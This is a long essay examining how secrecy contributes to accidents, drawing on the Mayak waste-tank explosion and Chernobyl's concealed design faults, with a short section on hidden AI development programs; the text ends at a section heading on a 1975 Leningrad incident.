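# Secrecy as a cause of accidents in hidden programs, from Soviet weapons plants to AI

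## What a hidden program is, and how secrecy could make it less safe

Inspectors, regulators, outside scientists and sometimes journalists usually check on the people who operate dangerous technologies. A program that its owners hide gets less of this scrutiny, or none. An old claim in the study of accidents is therefore that hiding a dangerous program makes it less safe, because secrecy removes outside review, keeps warnings from those who need them and protects those responsible. Much of the evidence comes from the Soviet Union, which did a great deal of its nuclear and biological work in secret and had severe accidents in both fields. The claim is also relevant to artificial intelligence (AI), since governments and companies could hide work on advanced AI systems too.

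In *Chernobyl*, the physicists Shlyakhter and Wilson (1992) called the 1986 reactor accident an inevitable outcome of bad design, bad management and bad communication, and blamed Soviet secrecy for much of the country's failure to handle modern technology safely. They argued that people can learn from others' mistakes only if they hear about them, so operators in a secretive system have to make every mistake themselves. But they also listed reactor physics, control rod design and missing operating rules among the causes, and accepted that no single cause explains the accident. The claim worth testing is that secrecy lets faults survive that someone would otherwise have caught.

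### Four things called secrecy

People use the word for at least four practices, and these do different kinds of damage.

An owner can hide that a program exists. Inspectors cannot ask to see a plant they have never heard of, and neighbours cannot prepare for an accident there. The Mayak plutonium works in the Urals, where a tank of radioactive waste exploded in 1957, was such a site.

An owner can also admit that a site exists but hide its purpose. In Sverdlovsk, where anthrax escaped in 1979, people knew about the military base but not about the biological weapons work inside it, which an international treaty had banned. Outsiders who don't know what a site does prepare for the wrong hazard or don't prepare at all.

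Compartmentalisation means giving each worker only the information that managers judge necessary for that worker's task, to limit what any one spy or defector can give away. Because it restricts information within a program, a program can be publicly known, and even open to inspectors, and still keep its own operators uninformed.

Finally, officials can suppress news of accidents at places everyone knows about. Chernobyl was a publicly known civilian power station, but the authorities suppressed the record of earlier accidents at reactors of the same type. According to the Sakharov Foundation's *Chernobyl*, the organisations that developed this reactor also worked on Soviet nuclear weapons and applied the secrecy of weapons work to it. The authorities even classified technical information about the accident at Three Mile Island, an American plant.

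A hidden program is one whose owners conceal its existence or true purpose from outsiders, including the bodies that would normally inspect it. A government publicly acknowledges a classified program but keeps its details legally secret. The distinction matters for safety because a government can send an inspector with the right clearance into a classified program without revealing those details. Chernobyl is useful evidence of what suppressing accident news can do when the plant itself is not hidden.

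### What a safe organisation is supposed to do

Such places are usually judged by their "safety culture". The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), a panel of outside experts at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), coined the term in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident. Others adopted it without agreeing on what it meant, so INSAG defined it in *Safety Culture* (1991) as the set of characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, which ensures that nuclear safety issues receive, as an overriding priority, "the attention warranted by their significance". Outside the nuclear industry, the term has come to mean the habits and rules by which any organisation gives safety the attention it deserves.

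INSAG's members expected every operator to say that it already met this definition, so they also described practices that an assessor could look for. In a plant that follows these practices, people from outside the normal chain of command regularly review how the plant trains staff, changes equipment and writes procedures. Staff learn the possible consequences of mistakes as well as the steps to carry out. Managers make sure that workers understand their colleagues' responsibilities and how these fit with their own. Researchers follow relevant work around the world and pass it to whoever is accountable for safety.

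A program run on strict secrecy can do very little of this. Compartmentalisation is nearly the opposite of teaching workers how their tasks fit together, and a plant that officially does not exist cannot ask outside experts for a second opinion. However, INSAG wrote for civilian power stations, and its list records what experienced people agreed on, not measurements of how many accidents each practice prevents. The list is therefore a good guide to where secrecy might do harm, but it cannot be used to estimate how much.

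### How organisations lose warnings

Before Chernobyl, sociologists were already studying why organisations so often miss warnings that look obvious afterwards. In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters*, Turner (1976) examined the public inquiries into three major disasters. He found that each had an "incubation period" in which events that conflicted with the official view of the hazards accumulated, unnoticed or misread, until something triggered the disaster. One cause common to all three was the neglect of complaints from outsiders.

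*Barry Turner* (Bills, Costello and Cattani, 2023) traces how Turner developed the idea in a later book. Complaints went unheeded because insiders held rigid beliefs about where danger lay. Information got lost in complicated situations, precautions became outdated without anyone mentioning it, and people were reluctant to fear the worst. Turner also considered how power lets strong organisations decide what counts as a hazard. *Organizational Disasters* (Choo, 2008) describes the same process as a filter, in which warning signals are lost, nobody acts, and the problems keep growing.

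Turner's outsiders at least got to complain. Nobody writes to the management of a plant that is not on the map.

Another sociologist, Ron Westrum, sorted organisations by how they handle information. In those he called pathological, leaders use information in their own power struggles, and staff learn to conceal problems. Bureaucratic organisations pass information through the proper channels, however slow. Generative organisations get it to whoever needs it. He found support in a comparison of eight hospital departments, where staff under the most open supervisors reported about ten times as many errors as staff under the least open. More reports do not mean more errors, though Westrum granted that there was little proof linking information flow to actual safety.

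Dmitry Chernov and Didier Sornette, risk researchers at ETH Zurich, assembled the largest collection of cases. *Causes of Failures in Intra- and Inter-organizational Risk Information Transmission* (Chernov, 2015) examined 45 past disasters and identified more than 30 reasons, recurring across countries and decades, why people had withheld or distorted information about risk. One of them is "national security secrecy". The list in *Averting Disaster Before It Strikes* (Chernov, Ayoub and colleagues, 2023) also includes short-term financial targets, permanent rush, weak internal control and bosses who will not hear bad news. Chernov, Ayoub and colleagues interviewed 100 managers and specialists from companies that run power stations, mines, oil fields and similar operations. Of these, 63 said that employees keep quiet for fear of blame, and 58 said that their superiors do not want to hear about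 problems because fixing them costs money.

Ordinary organisations lose warnings even without secrecy. Secrecy is a cause of accidents in its own right only if it makes accidents more likely than these ordinary failures already do.

Turner's three cases and Chernov's 45 are also all disasters. Bills and his co-authors quote the sociologist Charles Perrow's complaint that accident investigations cover only systems that failed, never similar ones that did not. If concealment turns up in nearly every disaster, that may be because it turns up in nearly every large organisation. Only a comparison with secretive programs that had no disaster could show whether concealment makes disasters more likely.

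### Five routes from secrecy to accidents

This research does provide five mechanisms by which secrecy could cause an accident or make one worse. A program can suffer from some of them and not others, so it helps to consider them separately.

Secrecy could make a program less safe most directly by removing independent review, meaning a safety check by people who do not answer to those responsible for output. A manager with a production target has reasons to judge a doubtful weld or a skipped test leniently, and an outside reviewer does not share them. A hidden program cannot use the ordinary inspectors, because letting them in would reveal it. In the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), INSAG judged that independent review would surely have exposed the reactor's design faults, and that such review, along with a rule requiring independent approval of changes, would have gone a long way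 towards averting the accident. INSAG was judging in hindsight a review that never took place, but it had studied the reactor closely. The Soviet Union did have a nuclear regulator, but INSAG noted that it was neither independent nor effective, so a country can lose this check without hiding anything.

Secrecy can also keep workers from understanding the hazards they work with. An operator who has never learned why a rule exists will bend it when it gets in the way, and will dismiss a strange instrument reading as a nuisance. The IAEA group warned that staff without a wider understanding may take wrong actions because they do not comprehend the risks. Compartmentalisation withholds that understanding by design. According to the Chernobyl plant's own history, *Reasons and scale of the accident*, the reactor's designers knew of its shortcomings and had not told the people operating it. Workers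 also cannot report a danger they do not recognise. In the interviews by Chernov and colleagues, 22 of the 100 respondents gave this as a reason why employees fail to disclose risks.

Secrecy can also keep operators from learning about precursors, the smaller, earlier events that show the fault that later causes a serious accident. Suppose ten plants share a design, and each has one revealing incident every ten years. Operators who share their reports learn of about one incident a year. An operator who hears nothing from the others learns only of its own, once a decade, and that incident may be the serious accident itself.

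One example comes from a power company that was not secret. In August 2009 a turbine broke loose at the Sayano-Shushenskaya hydroelectric station in Siberia and killed 75 workers. According to Chernov, vibration had slowly damaged the bolts holding down the turbine cover. The same thing had happened in 1983 at the Nurek station in Soviet Tajikistan, where nobody was hurt, and the ministry in charge did not circulate the details widely. For the next quarter-century, engineers at other stations kept treating such vibration as normal. The managers at Sayano-Shushenskaya had also known for months that this turbine was vibrating abnormally and had not warned headquarters. Headquarters already distrusted its station managers' reports so much that it had asked the company's security service to gather information separately, but this did not help.

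Secrecy can do further harm once an accident has begun. Firefighters and doctors need to know what has escaped, how much of it, and what not to do. When gas leaked from a pesticide plant in Bhopal in 1984, Chernov writes, the emergency services did not know which compounds had leaked or what the antidotes might be, so they could not give residents even simple advice. The Bhopal plant was not secret, and officials in a hidden program have an extra reason to hesitate in the hours when a warning would help most, because warning the neighbours means admitting that the program exists.

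Shlyakhter and Wilson thought that withholding information to prevent panic caused more trouble in the long run, because people who had been misled stopped believing accurate information too. Half-understood news can cause panic, and they found that belief in withholding it for this reason was common among Soviet officials whom they considered honourable. The resulting loss of trust is the fourth mechanism, and unlike the others, it makes accidents worse without making them more frequent.

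Last, secrecy can spare the people responsible for an accident any penalty. If no outsider learns of the accident, no outsider can sue, dismiss or vote out those who allowed it, so they have less reason to spend money on preventing another. The temptation also exists outside secret programs. Of the 100 people Chernov and colleagues interviewed, 27 said that senior managers prefer not to know about risks so that nobody can hold them responsible. The researchers note that after some major accidents, executives escaped prosecution by pleading ignorance, while their subordinates were prosecuted.

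But penalties can also make a program less safe. Fear of blame was the most common reason the interviewees gave for employees' silence. The IAEA group called the matter a "delicate balance" in which managers should discipline gross negligence, but never in a way that teaches people to hide their errors. A hidden program mainly loses the penalty on those who set the budget and the schedule, while its operators may still face plenty of punishment. This is the worst combination, because operators who see a danger have reason to keep quiet about it, and those who could pay for a remedy have no reason to ask.

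### A simple model of successive checks

A small calculation shows how much the loss of outside checks could matter. It is an illustration only, with invented numbers.

Suppose a program has four checks for dangerous faults. Its own safety staff catch 60 per cent of them, an independent reviewer 50 per cent, a government regulator 40 per cent, and outside scientists or other operators 30 per cent. If the checks are independent, 8.4 per cent of faults get past all four (0.4 x 0.5 x 0.6 x 0.7). If secrecy removes every check except the program's own staff, and they still catch 60 per cent, then 40 per cent of faults get through, nearly five times as many. The increase is this large even though none of the three lost checks catches more than half of the faults on its own.

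Even more faults get through if secrecy also weakens the remaining check. If compartmentalisation cuts the share of faults that staff catch from 60 to 40 per cent, then 60 per cent get through, about seven times the original figure.

But this assumes the checks are independent, and real checkers went to the same universities, read the same manuals and often depend on the same data. Suppose each check's success rate stays the same, but 30 in every 100 faults are of a kind that nobody doing the four checks would think to look for. The 60 faults the staff catch then all come from the other 70, as do those caught by every other check. Together, the four checks catch almost all of those 70 but miss all of the 30.

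| Checks in place | Faults that pass if the checks are independent | Faults that pass if 30 in 100 are invisible to every check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All four | 8.4% | about 31% |
| Own staff and one independent reviewer | 20% | about 33% |
| Own staff only | 40% | 40% |

In the right-hand column, hiding the program raises the number of missed faults by about a third, compared with nearly fivefold before. The outsiders were adding less than they seemed to, so losing them does less harm. If they find only faults the staff have already found, losing them does not increase the number of missed faults.

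Which column is closer to the truth depends on how differently the outsiders think and where they get their information. Turner suspected that insiders are especially prone to overlooking the same things. In a passage quoted by Bills and colleagues, he suggests that organisations coordinate their decision-makers partly by getting them all to neglect the same considerations. That favours the left-hand column, at least for reviewers from outside the organisation. But independent reviewers may still see only what the organisation shows them. In 1986, INSAG's experts accepted as plausible a Soviet account that put most of the blame on the Chernobyl reactor's operators. The Soviet delegation had not told them about the defect in the control rods, and the IAEA published their correction six years later.

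The table's middle row is the most relevant to anyone who has to keep a program secret. If the checks are independent, one outside reviewer is enough to halve the number of faults that get through.

### Three kinds of hidden AI program

Whether an AI program could have such a reviewer depends on why its owner is hiding it, and there are three main possibilities.

One kind of hidden program breaches an agreement. Suppose a group of states agrees to limit the training of the most capable AI models, and a government or company exceeds the limits. It has to hide either its computing centres or what it uses them for, much as the Soviet army hid the purpose of the base at Sverdlovsk. Any employee or outside reviewer could inform on it, so it has a strong motive to compartmentalise.

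Another is a classified state project, such as an AI system that a government builds for its armed forces or intelligence agencies. If the government acknowledges the project and withholds only the details, the project is strictly classified rather than hidden. It becomes hidden when the government conceals the project's existence or real aim from the bodies that would normally inspect it. In either case, the state can appoint cleared reviewers, who are independent and have legal access to secret information. It may not want to, but a cleared reviewer does not expose the project the way a foreign inspector would expose a treaty violation.

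The remaining kind of hidden program doesn't require a government. A company can train a model, keep it secret, and use it for the company's own research and software work. This is called internal deployment, whether or not the company ever releases the model. People know that the company exists and roughly what it does, but they don't know about the model or anything that has gone wrong with it. In that respect, the program is more like Chernobyl than Mayak. The company could show the model to a regulator in confidence, or let outside researchers test it, without losing much beyond some commercial advantage.

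In the model, the treaty-breaker has little choice but to rely on its own staff as the only check. A classified project could add an independent reviewer, and a company could have all four checks if it chose to or if the law required it.

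## Mayak and the 1957 waste tank explosion

The Mayak works had almost no oversight except from its own staff. It stood about 15 kilometres east of the town of Kyshtym in the southern Urals and made the plutonium for the first Soviet atomic bomb. *Radioactive Contamination at Chelyabinsk-65, Russia* (Cochran, Norris and Suokko, 1993) dates the start of construction to November 1945 and the start of the first reactor to June 1948. About 70,000 prisoners from 12 labour camps reportedly built the site. Soviet maps did not show it until 1989.

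The workers lived nearby in a closed city, then code-named Chelyabinsk-40 and now called Ozersk. The historian Kate Brown writes in *The Kyshtym Explosion* that the authorities vetted them for political reliability and made them sign oaths of secrecy. In return they got higher wages, good housing and medical care, and well-stocked shops, which people outside did not have. Workers who complained about a safety problem risked losing these benefits.

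*The Nuclear Disaster of Kyshtym 1957* (Rabl, 2012) reports that after the first Soviet bomb test in 1949, the government demanded ever more bombs in ever less time, and that 17,245 workers received radiation overdoses between 1948 and 1958. By the time of the explosion, the plant answered to the blandly named Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which was in charge of nuclear weapons. The health ministry had its own branch for workers at these sites, but this second line of authority worked under the same secrecy.

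### The Techa River

The plant at first poured its liquid radioactive waste into the Techa, a small river. About 28,000 people lived beside it, and many of them drank from it. In the summer of 1951, after more than two years of dumping, a radiation survey found that the river bed and floodplain were heavily contaminated. The 1,200 people of Metlino, seven kilometres downstream, received an estimated average dose of 1.4 sieverts. The limit for the plant's own workers in 1957 was 0.15 sieverts a year. Cochran and colleagues report that the waste exposed 124,000 people along the Techa and the rivers it feeds, and that nobody had warned them.

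In September 1951 the plant began sending the waste to Lake Karachay, which has no surface outlet. So insiders could find and respond to a serious mistake, but they were slow. The authorities did not start moving people away from the upper river until 1953, and they took until 1960 to move 7,500. The lake also became a hazard in 1967, when, after a dry winter and a hot summer, the wind blew radioactive dust from its exposed bed over 63 villages.

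The Techa is the clearest example at Mayak of harm that independent review could have prevented. An inspector would have needed only a sample from the river at Metlino, not expertise in plutonium chemistry, to object to putting reactor waste in drinking water.

### How the tank exploded

In 1953 the plant opened an underground store for its most radioactive liquid waste. To extract plutonium, workers dissolved used reactor fuel and separated the metals with acetate salts. The leftover solution contained up to 100 grams of sodium nitrate and 80 grams of sodium acetate per litre, along with fission products, the radioactive fragments of split uranium atoms, which give off heat as they decay. The plant kept the solution for about a year, until it was less radioactive, and then processed it again to recover the remaining plutonium and uranium.

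Nitrate supplies oxygen and acetate burns, so the two make a crude explosive when dry, though they are safe enough while dissolved in plenty of water. The store depended on cooling to keep the waste from drying out, and each steel tank sat in a concrete trench with water flowing around it.

Cochran and colleagues describe how this arrangement deteriorated. Some of the monitoring instruments failed, and the radiation in the trench was too intense for anyone to repair them. As the solution evaporated, the tanks gradually rose, which broke the seals on the waste pipes and contaminated the cooling water. The plant now had to treat this water in the same works that processed the waste. It did not have the capacity to do so, so it switched to cooling the tanks only periodically.

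Tank 14 held 70 to 80 tonnes of waste, mainly nitrates. Its temperature control failed and it received too little cooling water. Heat from radioactive decay evaporated the remaining water, and the dry salts reached 330 to 350 °C. At 4:20 p.m. on 29 September 1957 they exploded with the force of 70 to 100 tonnes of TNT, throwing off a metre-thick concrete lid. Batorshin and Mokrov (2013), writing for the plant in *Experience in Eliminating the Consequences of the 1957 Accident*, give much the same sequence and add that the cooling rules had been violated. Laboratory tests after the accident showed that the dry mixture ignites at 340 °C.

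Accounts disagree about how long the tank's cooling system had been broken before the explosion. The Norwegian Radiation Protection Authority's *The Kyshtym accident, 29th September 1957* (2007) dates the failure to the day of the explosion. Naseer (2023), in *The 1957 Kyshtym disaster*, writes that the plant had left it unrepaired for a considerable time. In a passage quoted in *Soviet nuclear disasters*, the writer James Mahaffey claims that a pipe broke in 1956 and that the engineers shut off the water and forgot about the tank for a year. The medical researchers in Chelyabinsk who have followed the exposed population place the failure in September 1957, and their account is probably the most reliable.

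A rough calculation supports the researchers. The tank contained about 740 petabecquerels (PBq) of radioactivity, or 740 million billion decays a second. That amount of this mixture gives off roughly 80 kilowatts of heat, enough to boil away about three tonnes of water a day. Without any cooling, the tank would have taken around three weeks to dry out. The fault must therefore have begun before the day of the explosion, but not necessarily as much as a year before. Three weeks is also long enough for someone with a working thermometer to have noticed the problem.

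About 90 per cent of the radioactivity fell within five kilometres of the tank. The other 74 PBq rose about a kilometre into the air, drifted north-east and settled within 11 hours over a strip some 300 kilometres long. The strip covered 23,000 square kilometres and 217 towns and villages, with about 270,000 inhabitants. Those figures overstate the accident's severity for most of these people, because they include all land where strontium-90, the most important long-lived contaminant, was at least twice the worldwide background level. Officials later set a safety limit at 20 times that threshold, and about 1,000 square kilometres exceeded it.

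### What people near the plant were told

The plant reacted quickly in some ways. Its specialists were out measuring radiation that same night, and within three days the authorities had approved an emergency program. They moved 1,100 people out of the three nearest villages within 7 to 14 days. The next 2,280 people left after about 250 days, and another 8,300 left between 330 and 670 days after the explosion. (Batorshin and Mokrov give somewhat higher totals.)

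Most of the evacuees moved too late to benefit much. The later groups had already received nearly all the radiation they were going to get, and the Chelyabinsk researchers concluded that moving them caused hardship without a worthwhile reduction in dose. The delay happened mainly because the authorities had nowhere fit for the evacuees to live, rather than because of secrecy.

Contaminated food is a better example of harm from secrecy. Only one laboratory in the Chelyabinsk and Sverdlovsk regions could measure radioactivity in food, and it belonged to Mayak. Regional authorities had little reason to set up another while the plant officially did not exist. Inspectors also had no radioactivity limits to apply until 7 May 1958, more than seven months after the explosion. Meanwhile, people ate the contaminated harvest of 1957. In the first two years, inspectors removed only 2 to 3 per cent of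 the area's yearly supply of food and fodder.

Some of this would have happened in an open program too. According to the Norwegian Radiation Protection Authority, the 1958 limits on strontium-90 in food were the first in history, so even a well-informed local official in 1957 would have had no limit to look up. But that official could have told farmers to cover their grain, much of which was in the open or in poorly covered stores when the fallout landed.

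Officials did not explain to the villagers what had happened. Rabl reports that the regional press took the strange colours in the sky for polar lights. Soldiers in protective suits told farmers to bury their crops, and according to Brown, whole families, including children, did so with bare hands and often bare feet. In early 1958 the authorities closed 700 square kilometres of the worst land and had the police guard it. People kept using parts of it because they had too little clean pasture and nobody had officially told them about the contamination.

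People inside the closed city already knew what the plant did, and they were better protected than people outside, who had more contaminated land and were told less about it. Batorshin and Mokrov describe checks on food in the city's shops and canteens, the withdrawal of contaminated clothes and banknotes, and printed advice on cleaning homes. Guards turned contaminated vehicles away at the gates. Even so, 3,000 employees left in the following months, and Brown writes that managers spent 11 million roubles persuading the rest that the city was safe.

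Batorshin and Mokrov also conclude that the evacuation was timely and that the authorities prevented panic. The Chelyabinsk researchers, who had less reason to defend the plant, judged the protective measures late and inadequate. An informant told the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) about panic in the town of Kamensk-Uralskiy, where every shop selling milk or meat closed until fresh supplies arrived two days later. The informant said people there became hysterical with fear of mysterious illnesses and were angry that a few prominent citizens wore radiation counters that nobody else could get. The CIA's March 1959 report, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) released in *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request*, is hearsay, but it fits what Shlyakhter and Wilson said about half-understood news.

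### Health effects

The explosion seems to have killed far fewer people than early reports suggested. Doctors who examined people from the contaminated villages found no acute radiation sickness, though many had low counts of some blood cells, which recovered within a few years. The plant maintains that no worker or villager developed radiation sickness, but Brown writes that several dozen people with radiation poisoning went to the local hospital. The two accounts may partly concern different groups, since the village examinations did not cover the soldiers and prisoners near the tank. Batorshin and Mokrov themselves give maximum doses of 0.6 to 1.2 sieverts for clean-up workers, four to eight times the annual limit.

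The best evidence on long-term effects comes from a group of 21,427 people who lived in the most contaminated part of the strip. Their average dose was 28 milligray to the stomach, which stands in for most organs, and 78 milligray to the bone marrow. (A gray measures the radiation energy absorbed per kilogram of tissue.) Researchers counted 1,039 deaths from solid cancers (all cancers except those of the blood) in this group in the 50 years to 2006, and attributed about 26 of them, or 2.5 per cent, to the accident. In a similar study of new solid cancer cases up to 2009, they attributed 27 of 1,426 to the accident.

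These numbers are uncertain. The estimated increase in solid cancer deaths was 6.7 per cent for each 100 mGy, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.6 to 14.1 per cent. The trend depended heavily on the small number of people with the highest doses. Individual dose estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, and by 2006 the researchers had lost track of about a third of the cohort because of migration or missing records. The study also leaves out most of the 270,000 people in the wider strip, though their doses were generally lower. Naseer gives 49 to 55 excess deaths, about twice what the cohort study supports.

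Mayak routinely and deliberately dumped waste into the Techa River for years, and this caused the worst known harm to its neighbours, more than the tank explosion did. According to Cochran and colleagues, a study of 28,100 people exposed along the Techa found 37 cases of leukaemia where 14 to 23 would have been normal. Researchers found no increase in leukaemia deaths in the 30 years after the explosion. The average dose to the bone marrow in Metlino, on the Techa, was about 20 times the average in the group exposed in 1957.

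### How the accident became known

In November 1976 Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet geneticist living in exile in London, wrote an article on dissident scientists for the British magazine *New Scientist*. He mentioned in passing that a store of nuclear waste had exploded in the Urals in 1958, and that hundreds of people had died. He had assumed that Western experts already knew about the explosion. Sir John Hill, chairman of the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority, called the story rubbish and a figment of the imagination.

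Medvedev set out to prove from published research alone that the accident had happened. Patterson (1979) described his method in a review of the resulting book, *Nuclear Disaster in the Urals*. In 1958 a former professor had offered Medvedev a job studying radioactivity in the accident area. He refused because he would not have been free to publish, but he knew the names of colleagues who accepted. Their names disappeared from the journals until the late 1960s, then reappeared on papers about lakes, soil, birds and trees contaminated with strontium-90 in supposed experiments at unnamed places.

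The experiments made no sense as planned experiments because they covered far more land and water than any responsible scientist would deliberately contaminate, and in one the radiation had killed whole stands of mature trees, with worse damage on the windward side. Medvedev worked out the location partly from the plants and animals in the papers. Soviet scientists had presented some of this work at an international conference in Geneva in 1971, in a session chaired by Sir John Hill, and nobody asked a question.

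Lev Tumerman, a Soviet scientist who had moved to Israel, also described the area in a letter to the *Jerusalem Post*. He wrote that in 1960 he had driven through empty country in the Urals, where signs told drivers not to stop and only the chimneys of destroyed houses were standing. In 1979 a team at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States reviewed more than 150 Soviet papers and agreed that a large area was contaminated.

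Many Western experts still did not believe there had been an explosion. In a 1979 article quoted in *Soviet nuclear disasters*, William Stratton and colleagues thought a steam explosion in a tank was very unlikely because engineers could calculate the heat exactly and design reliable cooling. They suggested the contamination was fallout from bomb tests at Novaya Zemlya, more than 1,000 miles away. In *An Analysis of the Alleged Kyshtym Disaster*, written at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, Soran and Stillman (1982) accepted that there was contamination but blamed years of careless dumping and chimney smoke. They were right that Mayak had poisoned the Techa without any explosion. But they also assumed that Mayak was largely a copy of Hanford, the American plutonium works, when the acetate process that made Mayak's waste explosive was not used in the West.

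The CIA had known since 1958 that something had happened. Its first report came from Soviet visitors and staff at the Brussels world's fair, according to a 1977 New Zealand Press Association story, *C.I.A. accused of hiding news of Soviet N-disaster*. The agency published nothing until a campaign group requested its files in 1977. It then released 14 documents and withheld 15.

The released documents support only part of Rabl's claim that the CIA had a clear picture by 1960 and stayed silent to protect the nuclear industry and avoid questions about Hanford. In the CIA's *The Kyshtym Nuclear Accident* (1978), an official advised the agency's director not to publish an account, because the CIA could get caught in the middle of the public debate over nuclear safety and waste. So there was a political motive, at least by 1978. But the same official thought a massive explosion in a waste store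 was scientifically incredible, and the informants' reports gave conflicting dates and no reliable cause. The CIA knew about an accident and kept quiet, but it does not seem to have understood what had exploded.

The Soviet government admitted the explosion in June 1989. According to the Deseret News' *ussr admits 57 n blast at weapons plant*, the state news agency, Tass, reported it in a brief item about a local dispute over a new nuclear power station. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Acknowledge 1957 Accident* quotes Tass's explanation for the long silence, that the plant was military. Medvedev had been right about the place and the exploding waste, wrong about the year, and probably wrong about the hundreds of deaths.

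### Secrecy, haste and unfamiliar chemistry

Haste explains much of the explosion. Managers under pressure to deliver plutonium built tanks with instruments that nobody could repair, and kept filling the tanks when the plant could no longer treat enough cooling water. A publicly known Soviet bomb program with the same deadlines might have made the same choices.

The technology was also new, but a chemist who knew what Mayak's waste contained could probably have recognised before 1957 that it might explode if it dried out. Experts at leading American laboratories didn't believe in the explosion even after Medvedev had told them about it, but they didn't know the waste's contents. Soran and Stillman considered what would happen if a Soviet waste pond containing ammonium nitrate and a flammable solvent dried out. They had guessed the wrong ingredients and the wrong container, but they saw that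 such a pond could explode like the fertiliser cargo at Texas City, Texas, in 1947.

The staff knew that a tank of hot radioactive waste had broken instruments and intermittent cooling. A reviewer could have recognized these as reason enough to intervene without understanding the chemistry. But the plant had no one independent of plutonium production who could order it to stop filling the tanks. Secrecy kept out any outsider who might have done this, though I doubt the Soviet leadership of the 1950s would have let even a cleared reviewer hold up bomb production. Secrecy therefore probably made the explosion more likely, but haste alone may have been enough to cause it.

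The case for blaming secrecy is much stronger for the river and for the months after the explosion. Deadlines and new technology do not explain why the plant did not warn 124,000 people about their water, or why it let farmers graze animals on closed land without telling them why it was closed.

Secrecy also kept others who stored such waste from learning from the accident. In December 1977, 20 years after Tank 14 exploded, the American congressman Morris Udall asked the US Department of Energy what the reported accident implied for the country's own radioactive waste. In its reply, preserved in the NRC file, the department said its safety analysts had been unable to conceive of a credible accident in which such waste exploded.

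## Chernobyl and the earlier warnings that were not acted on

The operators at Chernobyl, a civilian power station in Soviet Ukraine, knew too little about accidents at other Soviet reactors of the same type. On 26 April 1986 the station's fourth reactor exploded during a test. By then Soviet engineers had seen both of the faults that destroyed it, one of them at that reactor, and had proposed remedies.

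Before the Chernobyl accident, nobody shared the warning from a 1975 accident near Leningrad, but engineers who found a fault in the shutdown rods in 1983 reported it to every station with the same type of reactor. Chernobyl is therefore only partly an example of an accident that followed from unshared warnings, though it is the standard one. The fullest public account of both warnings is INSAG-7, a 1992 report by the IAEA's nuclear safety advisory group, which corrected the group's 1986 report, INSAG-1.

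### Two faults in the reactor

Chernobyl's reactors were a Soviet type called the RBMK. The core was a stack of graphite seven metres high and nearly 12 metres across, with more than 1,600 vertical channels running through it. Each channel held uranium fuel, and water flowing up past the fuel boiled, making steam for the turbines. When uranium atoms split, they release neutrons, which split more atoms. Graphite slows the neutrons, making them more likely to split atoms, while water absorbs some of them. Operators controlled the reaction with 211 rods made of a material that strongly absorbs neutrons. Most of the rods entered the core from above.

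One fault was that boiling sped up the reaction in an RBMK. Steam absorbs far fewer neutrons than water does, so when more of the water boiled, more neutrons survived to drive the reaction, and the hotter fuel boiled still more water. Engineers call this a positive void coefficient, the voids being the steam bubbles. Most Western reactors use water, rather than graphite as in the RBMK, to slow neutrons enough to sustain the reaction, so losing water weakens it.

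With fresh fuel and extra absorbers in the core, steam slightly reduced the power. As the fuel aged and operators removed the absorbers, steam began to raise it. The designers accepted this because running the reactor this way got more energy from each load of fuel. They had calculated that a core which lost all its water would shut itself down, but later calculations, beginning in 1980, showed that the loss would add about five times the reactivity needed to make a chain reaction run away in a fraction of a second.

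The other fault was in the control rods. Most rods had a length of graphite below the absorbing part, to keep water out of the channel while the rod was up. Water absorbs some neutrons and graphite absorbs almost none, so lowering a rod had more effect when its absorber replaced graphite instead of water. But the graphite was shorter than the core. When a rod was all the way up, its graphite sat in the middle, with 1.25 metres of water above it and 1.25 metres below. In the first few seconds of an emergency shutdown, the descending graphite pushed out the water at the bottom of the core, so less was absorbed there and the power rose.

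A few rods in this position did little harm. The danger came from withdrawing nearly all of them and then dropping them together, which took 18 seconds. Operators expressed the amount of control rod still in the core as an equivalent number of rods. Calculations after the accident showed that with about 30, an emergency shutdown cut the reaction sharply. With about 15, it did little for the first six seconds. With seven, it sped up the reaction for eight seconds.

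Under the station's rules, operators had to shut the reactor down if the number fell to 15. Nobody had told them that the shutdown system might fail below 15. They thought the limit was there to help them keep the power even across a very large core. They could not easily check the number, because the computer that calculated it stood about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes each time, and no alarm sounded when the number fell too low.

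### The night of the test

The test was meant to make the station safer. In a power cut, the diesel generators would need time to start, and the designers wanted the turbine to keep the cooling pumps running in the meantime as it spun down. Unit 4 had gone into service in December 1983 without anyone checking that this worked. Engineers had tried it at Unit 3 in 1982, but the turbine could not keep up the current for long enough. They had repeated the test with modified equipment in 1984 and 1985.

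Operators began to lower the power early on 25 April. At 2 p.m., with the reactor at half power, they disconnected the emergency cooling system as the test plan required. The grid controller in Kiev then asked them to postpone the test. They kept the reactor at half power until 11.10 p.m., still without emergency cooling.

Reducing the power let xenon, a gas that forms in the fuel and absorbs neutrons, build up for hours. At steady power the reaction destroys xenon about as fast as it forms, but after a reduction it destroys less. At 12.28 a.m., while an engineer was switching between two automatic control systems, the power fell from about 500 megawatts of heat to almost nothing. (Full power was 3,200.) The operators pulled out most of the remaining control rods to raise the power despite the xenon, and by about 1 a.m. they had reached 200 megawatts. They went ahead with the test at that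 level, although the plan called for 700.

The equivalent of only eight control rods was now left in the core. The operators did not know this. Engineers at another station worked it out from a magnetic tape after the accident. All eight cooling pumps were running, and water was entering the core only about three degrees below boiling point. Even a small rise in power would produce a lot of steam near the bottom, where the graphite ends of the rods would also raise the power.

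At 1:23:04 the operators cut off steam to the turbine, and the four pumps it was powering began to slow down. For 36 seconds the instruments showed nothing that required action. At 1:23:40 an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, and nobody has established why. Three seconds later, alarms showed that the power was too high and rising too fast. Fuel broke up and burst the channels around it. The space around the core could withstand the steam from two burst channels, but more than two burst, and the steam lifted the 2,000-tonne lid. This tore open the remaining channels and jammed the control rods halfway down.

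A Soviet commission under the engineer Nikolai Shteynberg, whose 1991 report the IAEA reprinted, concluded that pressing the emergency shutdown button started the accident. INSAG thought the control rods were probably decisive but that nobody could be certain. Three Soviet computer models put the peak of the surge between 3.5 and about 80 times the starting power, and none of them reproduced the alarms that came three seconds after the button was pressed. INSAG added that it hardly mattered whether the rods were the final cause, since they could have been and people had known about the fault for years.

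### Leningrad, 1975

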